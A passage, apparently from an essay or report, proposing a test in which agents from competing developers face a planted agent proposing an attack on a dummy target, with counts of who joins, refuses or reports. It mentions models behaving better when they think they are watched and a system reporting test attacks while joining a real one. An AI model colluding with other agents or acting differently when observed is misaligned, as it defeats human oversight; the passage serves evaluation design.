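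A better test would put agents from competing developers on the same network, with a task they could not complete honestly and a clear way to contact a person. Some groups would contain agents from only one developer, and others would contain agents from several. The evaluator would plant an agent that proposed an attack on a harmless dummy target, then count how many of the others joined, refused or reported it. Any reward for reporting would have to depend on the report being confirmed, or agents could gain by falsely accusing their rivals. If at least one agent reported the proposal in every one of 60 independent trials with mixed groups, the evaluator could be about 95 per cent confident that such groups fail to report it less than 5 per cent of the time under those conditions.

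The agents would also have to believe the situation was real. Some of the models Potter and Song tested behaved better when they thought people were watching. A system that recognised the test could report every dummy attack and still join a real one.
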